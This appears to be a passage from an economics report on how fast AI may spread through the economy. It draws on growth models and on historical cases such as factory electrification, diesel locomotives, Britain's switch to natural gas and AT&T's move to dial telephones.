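Formulas that treat the share of free work as fixed leave out its growth. Jones and Tonetti therefore built a model of the whole American economy in which automation continues. Production consists of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is set at 0.3. Firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, they take over more tasks, including some of the research that improves machines.

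The model was run with two rates of improvement. One is based on American business as a whole, where machines are estimated to have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do. If AI continues that pattern, economic growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be on the current trend.

In the computer industry, machines improved at least 9.5 points a year faster than workers. If AI brings that rate to the whole economy, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income really means that the model has stopped being a useful description of the economy.)

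The slow scenario depends heavily on the historical rate of automation, which nobody has measured well. Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks automated in each decade by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. When they halved the resulting rate of automation, the minimum advantage of machines over workers in business as a whole fell from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Other models with bottlenecks reach different results. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), tasks are also complements, but automation and investment together can still produce runaway growth. The same can happen in a model described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) if automation advances fast enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical tasks are bottlenecks. If machines can't do one of them at any price, people keep working however much computing power there is. Much of the disagreement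 is about whether and when machines will learn the last physical tasks. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

Economic data do not yet settle which side is right. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* follows twelve signs of explosive growth. In June 2026 it rated two of them as strong evidence, including the share of income that goes to capital, but output and productivity were growing at about their usual rates. Those rates fit poorly with Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, which starts with growth of 4.2% a year instead of 2%, but they don't rule out an explosion later. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower scenario in three versions, in which machines eventually do every task, never do the last 3%, or get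 ever closer to doing them all. Growth explodes only in the first version, but the three paths are indistinguishable for about the next 75 years.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, human labour is the scarce input. Firms can move capital freely between tasks and get any machine they pay for without waiting. If machines could rewire houses, firms in the model would use them as soon as they were cheaper than electricians, whereas real builders would have to wait for factories to make the robots.

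## Why electric motors took decades to change factories

Factory electrification is probably the most cited example in arguments that AI will spread slowly. Manufacturers seem to have first used electric motors in 1883, but motors didn't make up half of the power capacity in American factories until shortly before 1919, and the largest productivity gains came in the 1920s. The usual explanation is that motors brought little benefit until owners redesigned their factories around them.

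### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected this "line shaft" to the machines, usually through shorter shafts, and other belts ran up through holes in the ceiling to drive the floors above. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) uses engineers' reports of the time to describe how electricity changed this.

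At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver without having to change anything on the factory floor.

During the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called "group drive". General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could stop one workshop while the others kept running, and architects had more freedom in laying out factories. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive from one long shaft.

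The last step, "unit drive", put a motor on each machine and got rid of the shafts. The US Government Printing Office was running its presses this way by 1899, but unit drive probably didn't become the main form of electric drive until after the First World War. A few older factories kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

Only unit drive let owners lay out the whole factory by the flow of work. Shafts and belts wasted between a third and three-quarters of a steam engine's power, and longer shafts wasted more, so owners had reason to stack the machines on several floors close to the engine. Group drive eased this constraint, but each group of machines still had to line up under its shaft, and the building still had to carry the shaft's weight. With unit drive, power reached each machine through wires, which could go anywhere. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David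 and Wright, 1999) describes how this allowed light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order the product needed them. Cranes could also travel overhead where the belts had been. Ford's River Rouge complex, built between 1917 and 1928, had single-floor buildings with wide spaces between the supports, according to All About Lean's *Influence of Albert Kahn on Global Manufacturing* (2025).

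Electric drive helped factories more by raising output than by saving power. Fuel or electricity for the machines made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving would have cut total costs by less than 1%. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker advocated electric drive and may have had the best cases in mind, but the Printing Office also reported a 15% rise in output.

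### How fast motors spread

Devine's figures for the capacity of American factories to drive machinery show how long the change took. "Direct drive" means a steam engine, water wheel or other engine turned the shafts without electricity.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Direct drive (million horsepower) | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 5% |
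| 1909 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 25% |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 53% |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 9.3 | 78% |
| 1939 | 44.8 | 7.2 | 86% |

The slow retirement of steam engines can't explain the early part of this delay. Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added more direct drive than electric motors. If they had kept all their old equipment but used motors for all the added capacity, the electric share would have reached about half in 1909 instead of a quarter. Many buyers of new equipment were still choosing the old technology about 25 years after the first factory motor. Over the next ten years, nearly all the growth was electric, but direct drive didn't shrink much until the 1920s, when it fell by about a third.

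The electric share of capacity also overstates how much machinery electric motors drove in the later years. A motor that drives one machine must handle that machine's peak load, but machines in a group rarely peak together, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. If half the machines in a factory share a 100-horsepower steam engine and the other half have their own motors totaling 500 horsepower, electric motors make up 83% of capacity but drive only half the machines.

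### Paul David's explanation

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he tried to explain why productivity grew so slowly in the 1980s when computers seemed to be everywhere. He argued that electricity had raised productivity only after a similar delay. Economists now call both general purpose technologies, meaning technologies that many industries can use and that become much more valuable as users invent things that complement them.

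Adopting electricity could make a factory look less productive at first. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau's summary of David's paper, says that owners who added motors to their existing shafts and belts had more equipment but not much more output. Devine's figures fit this account. Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the 1920s.

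David and Wright find that total productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably common to most factories.

David and later authors name several causes of the delay, and they matter in different ways for AI.

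David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of electric motors before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing serviceable plants designed for steam or water power. Under the early-retirement rule, a small saving in power would never have justified replacing them. Buteau reports that the new designs spread fastest in growing industries such as tobacco and electrical machinery, where firms were building new factories anyway. But the cost of replacing old plants doesn't explain why so many new factories followed the old pattern. Mortensen (2015), in *Reclaiming the Daylight Factory*, notes that multi-storey concrete factories proliferated in the early twentieth century, well after engineers had begun to promote unit drive. Expensive city land may have been part of the reason.

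Electricity was expensive for large users. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal to do the work that a large one did with as little as 1.5, so motors saved money in small workshops long before they did in big factories. The real price of electricity fell slowly at first, by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). David and Wright date the substantial fall to 1914–1917.

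Cheap electricity depended on central power stations, which took decades to build. In 1909, 64% of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity the factories generated themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of it. Some data centres now generate their own electricity in much the same way. Utilities' generating capacity grew about 25-fold between 1902 and 1929, doubling roughly every six years.

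Engineers, architects and managers also had to learn how to design and run an electric factory. Most machine tools needed redesigning too, because they had pulleys for a belt and nowhere to mount a motor. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses. Some utilities tried to help manufacturers learn faster. In 1905, Detroit Edison began lending them motors and offering free engineering help, because simply adding motors to a factory didn't automatically make it more productive.

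David and Wright also attribute the productivity growth of the 1920s to higher wages, which had little to do with electricity. After mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to economise on labour. Some of the growth would probably have happened without unit drive.

### Was learning the main obstacle?

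Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, tried to measure how much learning mattered. In their model, a plant's basic design is fixed when it opens, but the plant becomes more productive as its managers and workers gain experience. They estimated the pace of learning from how American plants grow and shrink as they age, and found that learning continues for at least 20 years. An owner may therefore keep an old plant even when a better design is available, because managers and workers would have to start learning from the beginning in a new one.

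In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, once better designs start to arrive faster, the new designs take 46 years to produce half of output. Atkeson and Kehoe compare this with about 50 years for electric motors, counting from 1869, a rather arbitrary starting date because factories had no electric motors then. The time from 5% to 50% is a fairer measure, and the match is just as good, with 19 years in the model and about 20 in the data. When they set average learning to zero, the new designs take only four years to produce half of output.

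This is good evidence that learning alone could have caused a long delay, but it doesn't show that learning did cause it. In the model, capital moves freely between plants, so an owner who closes an old plant loses know-how but no building or machinery. The model also leaves out power stations and the falling price of electricity, so it can't be used to compare those causes with learning. Other economists, who look at how productivity changes as plants age, find much less learning. With one of their estimates in the model, the new designs reach half of output in six years.

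Atkeson and Kehoe conclude that a transition is slow only if firms have built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology. For computers to have spread as slowly as electricity, more than half the workforce would have had to work in organisations whose practices were over 60 years old. On this view, AI should spread more slowly in an industry that has spent decades perfecting one way of working than in one that reorganises every few years.

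David (2000) defends the comparison with electricity against critics who think computers spread much faster. He calculates that "secondary" motors' share of factory power grew by about 26% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly as fast as computers' share of equipment services between 1979 and 1997. He uses secondary motors as a sign of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. But in Devine's tables, secondary motors are those that run on electricity the factory generates itself, whether they drive one machine or fifty, and their share grew only about half as fast as David says. The close match between the two growth rates is weak evidence that new technologies follow a common timetable.

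*Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) presents a more basic challenge. It compares five countries and finds no general productivity boost from electricity. American productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s. In Britain and Japan the improvement was spread over the whole period between the wars, in France it stopped in the 1930s, and in Germany it was too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, growth in electricity use per worker correlated only weakly (0.22) with growth in labour productivity.

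The British result is compatible with the redesign explanation. A firm could use much more electricity by installing a furnace, without rearranging its machines, and five years is a short time for a new layout to show benefits. But the differences between countries are a good reason not to base a timetable for AI on the United States alone. American manufacturers had unusually cheap power, and British manufacturers paid about 50% more in the mid-1930s.

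### Does AI replace a part or need a new system?

Putting a motor where the steam engine had been was a part replacement, because everything around it stayed the same. Unit drive in a new single-storey factory was a system redesign. AI can be used in both ways, and many of its developers are trying hard to make it a part replacement:

- Software agents can work with the programs, files and websites that office workers already use.
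- Humanoid robots have arms and legs so that they can use stairs, doors and tools made for people.
- Self-driving cars use ordinary roads and share them with human drivers.

Partial replacement also saves more with AI than it did with motors. Power made up 3% or less of a factory's costs, and a motor could save only some of that, while AI can save wages. If wages make up 40% of a firm's costs and AI does a quarter of the work for almost nothing, total costs fall by nearly 10%, even if the firm changes nothing else.

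Other gains do need a new layout. A warehouse can put a two-legged robot in its existing aisles, but wheeled robots that carry whole shelves to the packers work best on a flat, open floor that people stay off. Driverless cars could cross a junction without stopping only if no human drivers or pedestrians were in the way. Textile World's *Automation Drives Construction* gives an older example from textile mills, where automated spinning equipment needed a different floor plan and high-speed looms needed stronger floors. *Microfactories Offer Big Benefits* (Weber, 2024) reports that some electric-car makers are interested in small, highly automated "microfactories", partly because conventional car plants contain so much fixed equipment.

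Some redesigns require no construction. If an AI agent can assess a loan application in a minute but a committee approves loans once a month, the bank needs a new approval procedure. Such changes should cost less than rebuilding, but nothing forces a firm to make them. Buteau points out that a factory eventually deteriorates, while an inefficient information system can keep running indefinitely.

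At least in its early uses, AI looks more like a part replacement than the electric motor did. Firms can save substantial amounts before they redesign anything, though these easy savings may make the redesign seem less urgent.

### Could AI do the redesigning itself?

People who expect AI to spread quickly have a good reply to the comparison with electric motors. Factory owners in 1900 had to wait for human engineers to invent better layouts, test them and teach them to others. A capable AI could study a factory, plan the new layout, write the control software and train the staff. Detroit Edison had a limited number of engineers to send out, but copies of an AI that had learned from one factory could start work on a thousand others as soon as there was enough computing power to run them. Binder's comparison of AI workers with newly arrived skilled labourers relies on a similar idea.

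The reply is much stronger for some of the causes of delay than for others:

| Cause of delay in electrification | What capable AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new designs | Plan layouts and share lessons between sites | Physical trials and the owner's consent |
| Useful life left in old plants | Find cheaper retrofits | The cost of replacing things that still work |
| Price of electricity (now also of computing and robots) | Do each task with less computing | The cost of chips, power and machines |
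| Too few central power stations (now also data centres) | Speed up design and paperwork | Permits, manufacturing and construction |

Even with AI, some learning would still take time, because some faults show up only after a production line has run for months. A machine maker that receives a perfect design for a new lathe would also still have to retool its factory. AI could also help owners run their old plants better. In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, owners keep old plants because of what they know about them, so AI would speed up the transition only if it helped new plants more than old ones.

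That model leaves out the wait for buildings and machines, so its four-year transition isn't a forecast of what would happen if AI did all the learning. The turnover formula gives a more realistic estimate. In 1899 motors had 5% of factory power capacity, and total capacity was growing by about 6% a year. If every buyer from then on had known how to use motors and had access to cheap electricity, and owners had retired 3% of their old equipment each year, motors would have reached half of capacity in about seven years instead of nearly twenty.

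Much of that speed would have come from the rapid growth of American manufacturing. With no growth and the same retirement rate, motors would have taken about 21 years.

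## How quickly past infrastructure was replaced

Factory electrification is a single case, and some technologies have spread much faster. Diesel locomotives took over most American rail freight in about 12 years, although the railways they ran on had taken more than half a century to build. Data on many such changes give a rough idea of how long new infrastructure takes to spread and why some replacements are quick.

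### The S-shaped curve

Most technologies spread slowly at first, then faster, and then slowly again as they run out of new users. Researchers usually describe this pattern with the logistic curve:

share = 1/(1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

Here the share is a fraction of the technology's final level, *m* is the year it gets halfway there, and *b* sets the speed.

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, meaning the progress made divided by the progress still to come. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same percentage every year. They are 1 to 9 at the 10% point and 9 to 1 at the 90% point, so they grow 81-fold in between. That takes ln(81)/*b* years, or about 4.4/*b*. This 10–90% time is the usual measure of how long a technology takes to spread.

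The 10–90% time is 12 years if the odds grow by 44% a year, and 55 years if they grow by 8.3% a year. Getting from 1% to 10% and from 90% to 99% together takes about as long as getting from 10% to 90%, so a technology with a 10–90% time of 12 years needs about 25 years to get from 1% to 99%.

The turnover formula used earlier assumes that every buyer chooses the new type from the first day, so the new type's share grows fastest at the start. The logistic curve instead allows for a period when most buyers still choose the old type, as American factory owners did until about 1909.

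A logistic curve is much better at describing a finished change than at forecasting an unfinished one, because it depends on the final level, which is not yet known during the change. Grübler (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, fitted several S-shaped curves to the length of Britain's railways up to 1912, sixteen years before the network reached its maximum. The estimates of the final length ranged from 6% too low to 27% too high.

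The problem is worse early on, when the final level of use is unknown. Workers now use generative AI in about 6% of American work hours. If that figure levels off at 10%, the spread is already more than half over. If it ends up at 100%, AI has not yet reached 10% of its final level, where the usual measure begins.

### Start date, region and level

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that dial service covered 32% of AT&T's system by 1930, 60% by 1940 and all of it by 1978. AT&T therefore took about 17 years from its first installation to convert half the system and 59 years to convert all of it, finishing 89 years after the switch was invented.

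Long gaps between invention and first use are normal. *Time for a Change* (Grübler, 1996) cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations in which the gap was typically 15 to 40 years. Robots that can rewire a house may still be in this gap, though language models are already past it.

Pioneers are usually slower to build infrastructure than the countries that copy them. Canals took 84 years to grow from 10% to 90% of their final extent in England, 41 in France and 31 in the United States. Later builders could copy designs that already worked, but they also tend to build less. When Grübler wrote in 1996, the United States had almost 600 cars per 1,000 people, Britain had about 400 and Japan about 300. Rapid adoption had begun around 1910 in the United States, around 1930 in Britain and only in the 1950s in Japan.

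The pioneers of a technology can also be slow to give it up. England moved away from coal-fired steam later and more slowly than southern Europe, which had never relied on it as heavily. This is an example of lock-in, where past investment in long-lived equipment limits later choices.

The level of the change makes an even bigger difference. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, compare transport in the United States and the Soviet Union (Grubler and Grübler are the same person). The figures are 10–90% times in years, and the Soviet ones include Tsarist Russia:

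| Level of change | Example | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machine on an existing network | Steam locomotives replaced | 12 | 13 |
| Upgrade of an existing network | Treated sleepers (US), electrified track (USSR) | 26 | 27 |
| One new network | Railways | 54 | 37, then 44 for a second wave |
| All transport networks together | Canals, railways, roads and air routes | 80 | 80 |

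The similarity between a market economy and a planned one is striking, but eight or nine numbers from two countries are too few to establish a general law. There seems to be no single answer to how long railways took to spread, since a new type of locomotive took about 12 years and a new network took about 50.

### Canals, railways and roads

Grübler's 1990 study is the fullest record of how long transport networks took to build. These are its 10–90% times in years, with the British figures covering England for canals and the United Kingdom for railways:

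| Network | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | 84 | 41 | 31 |
| Railways | 57 | 47 | 55 |
| Surfaced roads | – | – | 65 |

Each of the American networks took longer to complete than the one before, partly because each grew to roughly ten times the length of the last. The length built per year therefore rose from one network to the next.

English canals were more than 90% complete by 1830, so competition from railways did not stop their construction, but it later led canal companies to cut their charges by a third to a half. By 1883, railway companies controlled more than half of the canal mileage. In the United States, the canal network shrank from about 7,000 km before 1870 to less than 2,900 km by the end of the century. Even infrastructure as durable as canals can therefore be retired early if something faster takes its customers.

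A network can lose its most valuable traffic within years even if it survives for a century. In France, passenger and mail boats stopped running soon after the railways appeared, while canals kept carrying heavy, cheap goods for much longer.

Grübler also measured replacement by each network's share of total length. On this measure, American railways took about 45 years to replace canals, and roads took about 80 years to replace railways. Railways' share peaked around 1870, but companies kept adding track for more than half a century, until the late 1920s.

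Length is a crude measure because a mile of canal and a mile of road carry different amounts of traffic. Grübler instead used the value of the capital stock for Canada and again found that roads took about 80 years to replace railways.

Some networks helped each other grow. The American telegraph expanded alongside the railways, and oil pipelines expanded alongside the roads. Grübler argues that a new network also needs a new kind of machine to run on it. Horses pulled wagons on rails in the coalfields before steam locomotives arrived, but long-distance transport changed only when rails were combined with steam. Better roads did little for road haulage until the internal combustion engine replaced the horse.

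AI could spread through new machines that use existing networks. A driverless truck can use roads built for human drivers, just as the first cars used roads built for horses. But if the truck is electric and its depot needs a bigger grid connection, the pace of adoption may depend on how soon the depot gets one.

Grübler noticed that the need for new fuel infrastructure would hold back zero-emission cars. The United States could in principle replace its whole car fleet within two or three decades, because nearly all the cars on the road would wear out in that time, but building the new fuel supply and delivery networks would take longer.

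Networks spread slowly even compared with other innovations. Grübler collected 265 cases of technological, economic and social change in the United States. The most common time to grow from 10% to 90% of the final level was between 15 and 30 years, but some cases took two or three centuries, which pulled the average up to around 40 to 60 years. Grübler also thought that individual technologies were spreading no faster than in the past, and that the pace of change seemed to have risen because many more technologies were spreading at once.

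### The dispute over energy transitions

Energy researchers disagree sharply about how fast such changes can happen. Vaclav Smil, an environmental scientist at the University of Manitoba, is the best-known advocate of the view that they are slow. Grubler and colleagues summarise his argument as "scale matters", meaning that the world's fossil-fuel infrastructure is too large, complex and expensive to replace quickly. Coal, for instance, supplied about 5% of the world's energy around 1840 and did not reach half until around 1900.

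Sovacool (2021) quotes a description of energy transitions as "inherently prolonged affairs", particularly in large countries that use a lot of energy per person. But Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, thinks they can go faster. Sovacool's *How long will it take* (2016) contrasts the slow view with ten national or regional cases, including cooking gas in Indonesia, improved stoves in China, natural gas in the Netherlands, nuclear power in France and air conditioning in the United States. Sovacool's *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016) describes the fast view, which holds that many transitions have taken between a few years and "a decade or so".

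Grubler and colleagues reply that a "transition" is a change in a whole energy system, such as the move from wood and muscle to coal and steam, and that these cases don't qualify. By that definition, a household that swaps its kerosene stove for a gas one has only changed a device. They make several specific objections of varying strength.

Sovacool counts a transition as complete when the new technology has 25% of the market, whereas the historical studies use 50%, so Grubler and colleagues double Sovacool's durations. For eight of the ten cases, the range goes from 3–16 years to 6–32 years.

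Doubling the time to reach 25% of the market seems to overestimate the time to reach 50%, at least if the cases start at 1%. On a logistic curve, getting from 1% to 25% takes about three-quarters as long as getting from 1% to 50%, so the corrected range would be about 4 to 21 years. (Doubling would be right if the cases started at 10%.) The corrected range is still far shorter than the 47 to 69 years that Grubler and colleagues give for the twentieth-century transitions of western European economies, so the choice of 25% or 50% as the end point explains only a small part of the disagreement.

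A better objection is that one of the fastest cases, flex-fuel cars in Brazil, measures new sales rather than all cars on the road. By 2009, about 90% of new cars sold there could run on either petrol or ethanol. A year later, such cars made up only 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied just 18% of the energy used in Brazilian road transport. Similarly, every new American car had a catalytic converter within a year of their introduction, but they took 10 years to reach 80% of the fleet and 20 years to reach 98%.

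Another objection is that Sovacool's cases leave out the early years. Grubler and colleagues cite a study of 16 energy technologies, which took an average of 22 years to get from their first regular sales to 2.5% of potential users. This early phase was relatively short for nuclear power and jet aircraft, which emerged around the Second World War. Indonesia could skip most of it because gas stoves were already common elsewhere. By the 2.5% threshold, generative AI is well past its early phase in the United States, while driverless trucks and humanoid robots are still in theirs.

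Grubler and colleagues add that the fast cases were in small or late markets, gave users large and immediate benefits, and often had strong government support. Indonesia, for example, gave away the stoves and subsidised the gas. Grubler and colleagues say Sovacool begins to recognise these conditions in the conclusion to the 2016 article, and they accept that some cities, sectors and technologies can change quickly.

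So the two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a transition, and less about how long particular changes took. With AI, a single industry could benefit greatly from replacing its equipment quickly, as Indonesian households did, but such cases don't show that the whole economy could change equally fast.

### Replacements that took about a decade

Grübler reports that the switch from horses to cars on American roads went from 10% to 90% complete in only 12 years. Within three decades, the millions of horses and mules used for transport were almost gone. This could happen without owners getting rid of healthy animals early, because a working horse lasted about 10 to 12 years. Owners who bought a car when their last horse could no longer work would have switched within about a decade.

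The first cars could use existing roads, though not always comfortably. Surfaced roads took much longer to spread. As they spread, people began using cars in ways they had never used horses, such as commuting from distant suburbs. Replacing horses was therefore only the first of the car's effects on the economy.

Diesel locomotives in the United States also took 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of traffic. On Grübler's fitted curve, they reached 10% around 1944, half in 1950 and 90% around 1956. Steam locomotives were gone by 1961. Britain and the Soviet Union switched about a decade later but at nearly the same speed, while France and West Germany took around 17 years.

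This was too fast for railways to have been replacing locomotives only as they wore out. A steam locomotive could last 30 years or more, so if railways had waited for each one to wear out, the 10–90% time would probably have been at least 24 years. Some railways retired locomotives early, including British Railways, which built its last steam locomotive in 1960 and withdrew it in 1965.

The American figures, however, measure traffic, not the number of locomotives. A railway could leave its steam engines idle and run its diesels all day, much as utilities keep old power plants for hours of peak demand. Diesels needed less maintenance and no water stops, so it made sense to use them as much as possible. Diesels also ran on the same tracks as steam engines, and a railway that owned both the tracks and the trains could decide for itself when to switch.

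Britain's conversion to natural gas is an even clearer case of infrastructure being retired early on purpose. Until the 1960s, British homes burned town gas, which local gasworks made mainly from coal. After companies found natural gas under the North Sea, the state-owned gas industry decided to convert every customer, and it converted about 13 million homes between 1967 and 1977.

Natural gas contains about twice as much energy per cubic metre as town gas, so fitters had to adapt or replace the burners in people's cookers and heaters. Because one pipe can't carry both gases to different customers, fitters went through the country district by district and converted every appliance in an area at about the same time, without waiting for old ones to wear out.

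The industry closed gasworks that could have kept running, including some built only a few years earlier, and laid new high-pressure pipelines to bring the gas inland. But it kept the local mains under the streets. Replacing them would have meant digging up nearly every street in the country, which might have taken more than ten years.

China built a large high-speed railway network quickly. It opened its first 350 km/h line in 2008 and had about 48,000 km of high-speed railway by the end of 2024, almost one and a half times the length of Britain's entire railway network at its peak. China benefited from starting late, since Japan had opened the first high-speed line in 1964 and foreign manufacturers could supply trains and designs.

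Grübler wrote in 1990 that developing countries were unlikely to build railways on nearly the scale of the industrial countries. Relative to land area, that is still true of China, which is about forty times the size of Britain. But a forecast based on the end of railway building elsewhere would hardly have predicted how much railway China went on to build. The new lines mostly added to the old network instead of replacing it, so they are better evidence about construction than about turnover.

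### Replacements that took a generation or more

Tractors took much longer to replace horses on American farms than cars took to replace them on the roads. Farmers had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, 14 million in 1940 and 3 million in 1960. The number of tractors rose from about 250,000 in 1920 to 1.6 million in 1940 and 4.7 million in 1960. The number of animals had fallen by about 12% by 1925 and by 88% 35 years later, in 1960.

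Many early tractors were too heavy and clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one for ploughing still needed horses for other jobs. In the mid-1920s, manufacturers began selling tractors that could both plough and weed, but the Depression soon left many farmers unable to buy one. A shortage of infrastructure doesn't explain the slow switch from horses to tractors, because tractors could work in the same fields and fuel was becoming easier to buy as cars spread.

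Horses also cost a farmer less in cash than their true cost, because they ate crops grown on the farm and produced their own replacements. A small farm might not have had enough work to justify a tractor even after tractor prices fell. By Salter's rule for retiring equipment early, these farmers were right to keep their horses until tractors got better, wages rose or farms grew.

AT&T introduced its first dial telephones 30 years after Strowger's invention and took another 59 years to finish converting to dial service. Its slowness is harder to explain, because the company seemed well placed to move quickly. It dominated the industry, made its own equipment, had plenty of money and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s. It could also plan the whole change itself, without having to persuade thousands of separate owners.

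The early switches did not save AT&T much money or improve on manual service. That changed by the late 1910s, when the company's engineers expected automatic exchanges to cut the number of operators they needed by 70 to 80%. AT&T had a strong reason to want this, because its labour needs grew faster than its number of customers. A network with *n* users has about *n*²/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 users has more than a billion. As networks grew, operators in big cities had to learn more exchange names and pass calls through more operators.

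Feigenbaum and Gross found that the seemingly narrow task of connecting calls was tied to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped callers who didn't know the number and handled emergencies. To replace them, the company needed new ways to do all of this, as well as new telephones, new directories, mechanics to maintain the switches and regulators' approval for any change in prices.

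Telephone numbers were also an obstacle to dialing. Callers in large cities used to give the operator the name of an exchange followed by four digits, but they couldn't dial a name on a telephone that had only numbers. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the numbers, so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name.

These problems explain the delay before 1919 better than they explain why conversion took so long afterward. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but Feigenbaum and Gross think these interruptions were too short to explain the slow conversion. Their main explanation is that automatic switching saved much less in small towns. A few operators could easily handle a small exchange, and fewer customers shared the cost of a machine. AT&T converted these towns as equipment improved or the number of customers grew.

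A logistic curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures implies that AT&T took about 38 years to go from 10% to 90% dial telephones. The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because the curve puts AT&T at 10% two years before its first dial telephone. The change still took about three times as long as the switch to diesel locomotives.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it might be a bad guide to other firms. Regulators limited its return on capital, which could have weakened its interest in cutting costs. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave AT&T a reason to buy expensive equipment, because it could use the spending to justify higher prices. Even so, a competitor might have moved sooner. Some independent telephone companies adopted Strowger's system early, especially in rural areas where it was difficult to pay an operator to work through the night.

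### What separates fast from slow

The table brings the main cases together. The durations are not all measures of the same thing, so small differences between them mean little.

| Replacement | Years taken | Old equipment scrapped early? | Who coordinated? | Could it run on the old network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses by cars on US roads | 12 (10–90%) | Mostly not | Nobody | Yes |
| Steam by diesel on US railways | 12 (10–90%) | Probably often | Each railway company | Yes |
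| Town gas by natural gas in Britain | 10 (start to finish) | Gasworks, yes | State-owned gas industry | Yes, plus new supply pipelines |
| High-speed railways in China | 16 (2008–2024) | Mostly an addition | The state | Mostly not |
| Horses by tractors on US farms | About 35 (12–88%) | Mostly not | Nobody | No network needed |
| Canals by railways in the US | About 45 (10–90%) | Many canals closed | Nobody overall | No |
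| Operators by dial service at AT&T | 59 (start to finish) | Unclear | One company | Telephone lines, but not exchanges |

A new technology tends to spread faster when it can use an existing network. Cars, diesel locomotives and natural gas all spread quickly through networks that others had spent decades building. But tractors still took a generation to spread, even though they needed no new network. Grubler and colleagues report that electric lighting supplied 80% of American lighting within 25 years, despite needing a new network. The earlier British shifts to gas lighting and whale-oil lamps took between 75 and 126 years.

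A central coordinator matters most when users have to switch together. British homes on the same gas main had to switch at the same time, and a state-owned monopoly could organise that. Nobody needed to coordinate the switch to cars, because one family could buy a car while its neighbours kept their horses. AT&T could coordinate its own changes but still made them slowly, because a central planner has no reason to hurry an unprofitable change.

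More generally, the speed of replacement seems to depend on how much the buyer gains relative to the cost of switching. Grubler and colleagues describe two classic studies, by the economists Edwin Mansfield and Stephen Davies, that together covered 34 industrial innovations. The 10–90% times ranged from 2 years for tin cans in American brewing to 52 years for an electric humidity gauge in British textile mills. The upfront cost, the expected profit and the industry accounted for most of the differences. In Mansfield's sample, an innovation that cost twice as much upfront had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

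This fits the cases in the table fairly well. A diesel locomotive was expensive, but it saved a busy railway money every day. A tractor did much less for a farmer with 40 acres, and a dial exchange did little for a village with 200 telephones. The same technology can therefore spread quickly among large users and slowly among small ones, and the change is complete only when the small users have switched.

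It also means that a cheaper robot would spread faster, because the buyer would need less money upfront and would earn a higher return on it.

### Small units and large ones

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compares energy technologies by unit size. "Granular" technologies, such as solar panels, come in small, cheap units that factories make in large numbers, while "lumpy" ones, such as nuclear power plants, come in big, expensive units that cannot be divided. The main findings are that granular technologies spread faster, carry less risk and improve more quickly. Wilson also sets out these findings in a 2023 presentation, *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation*.

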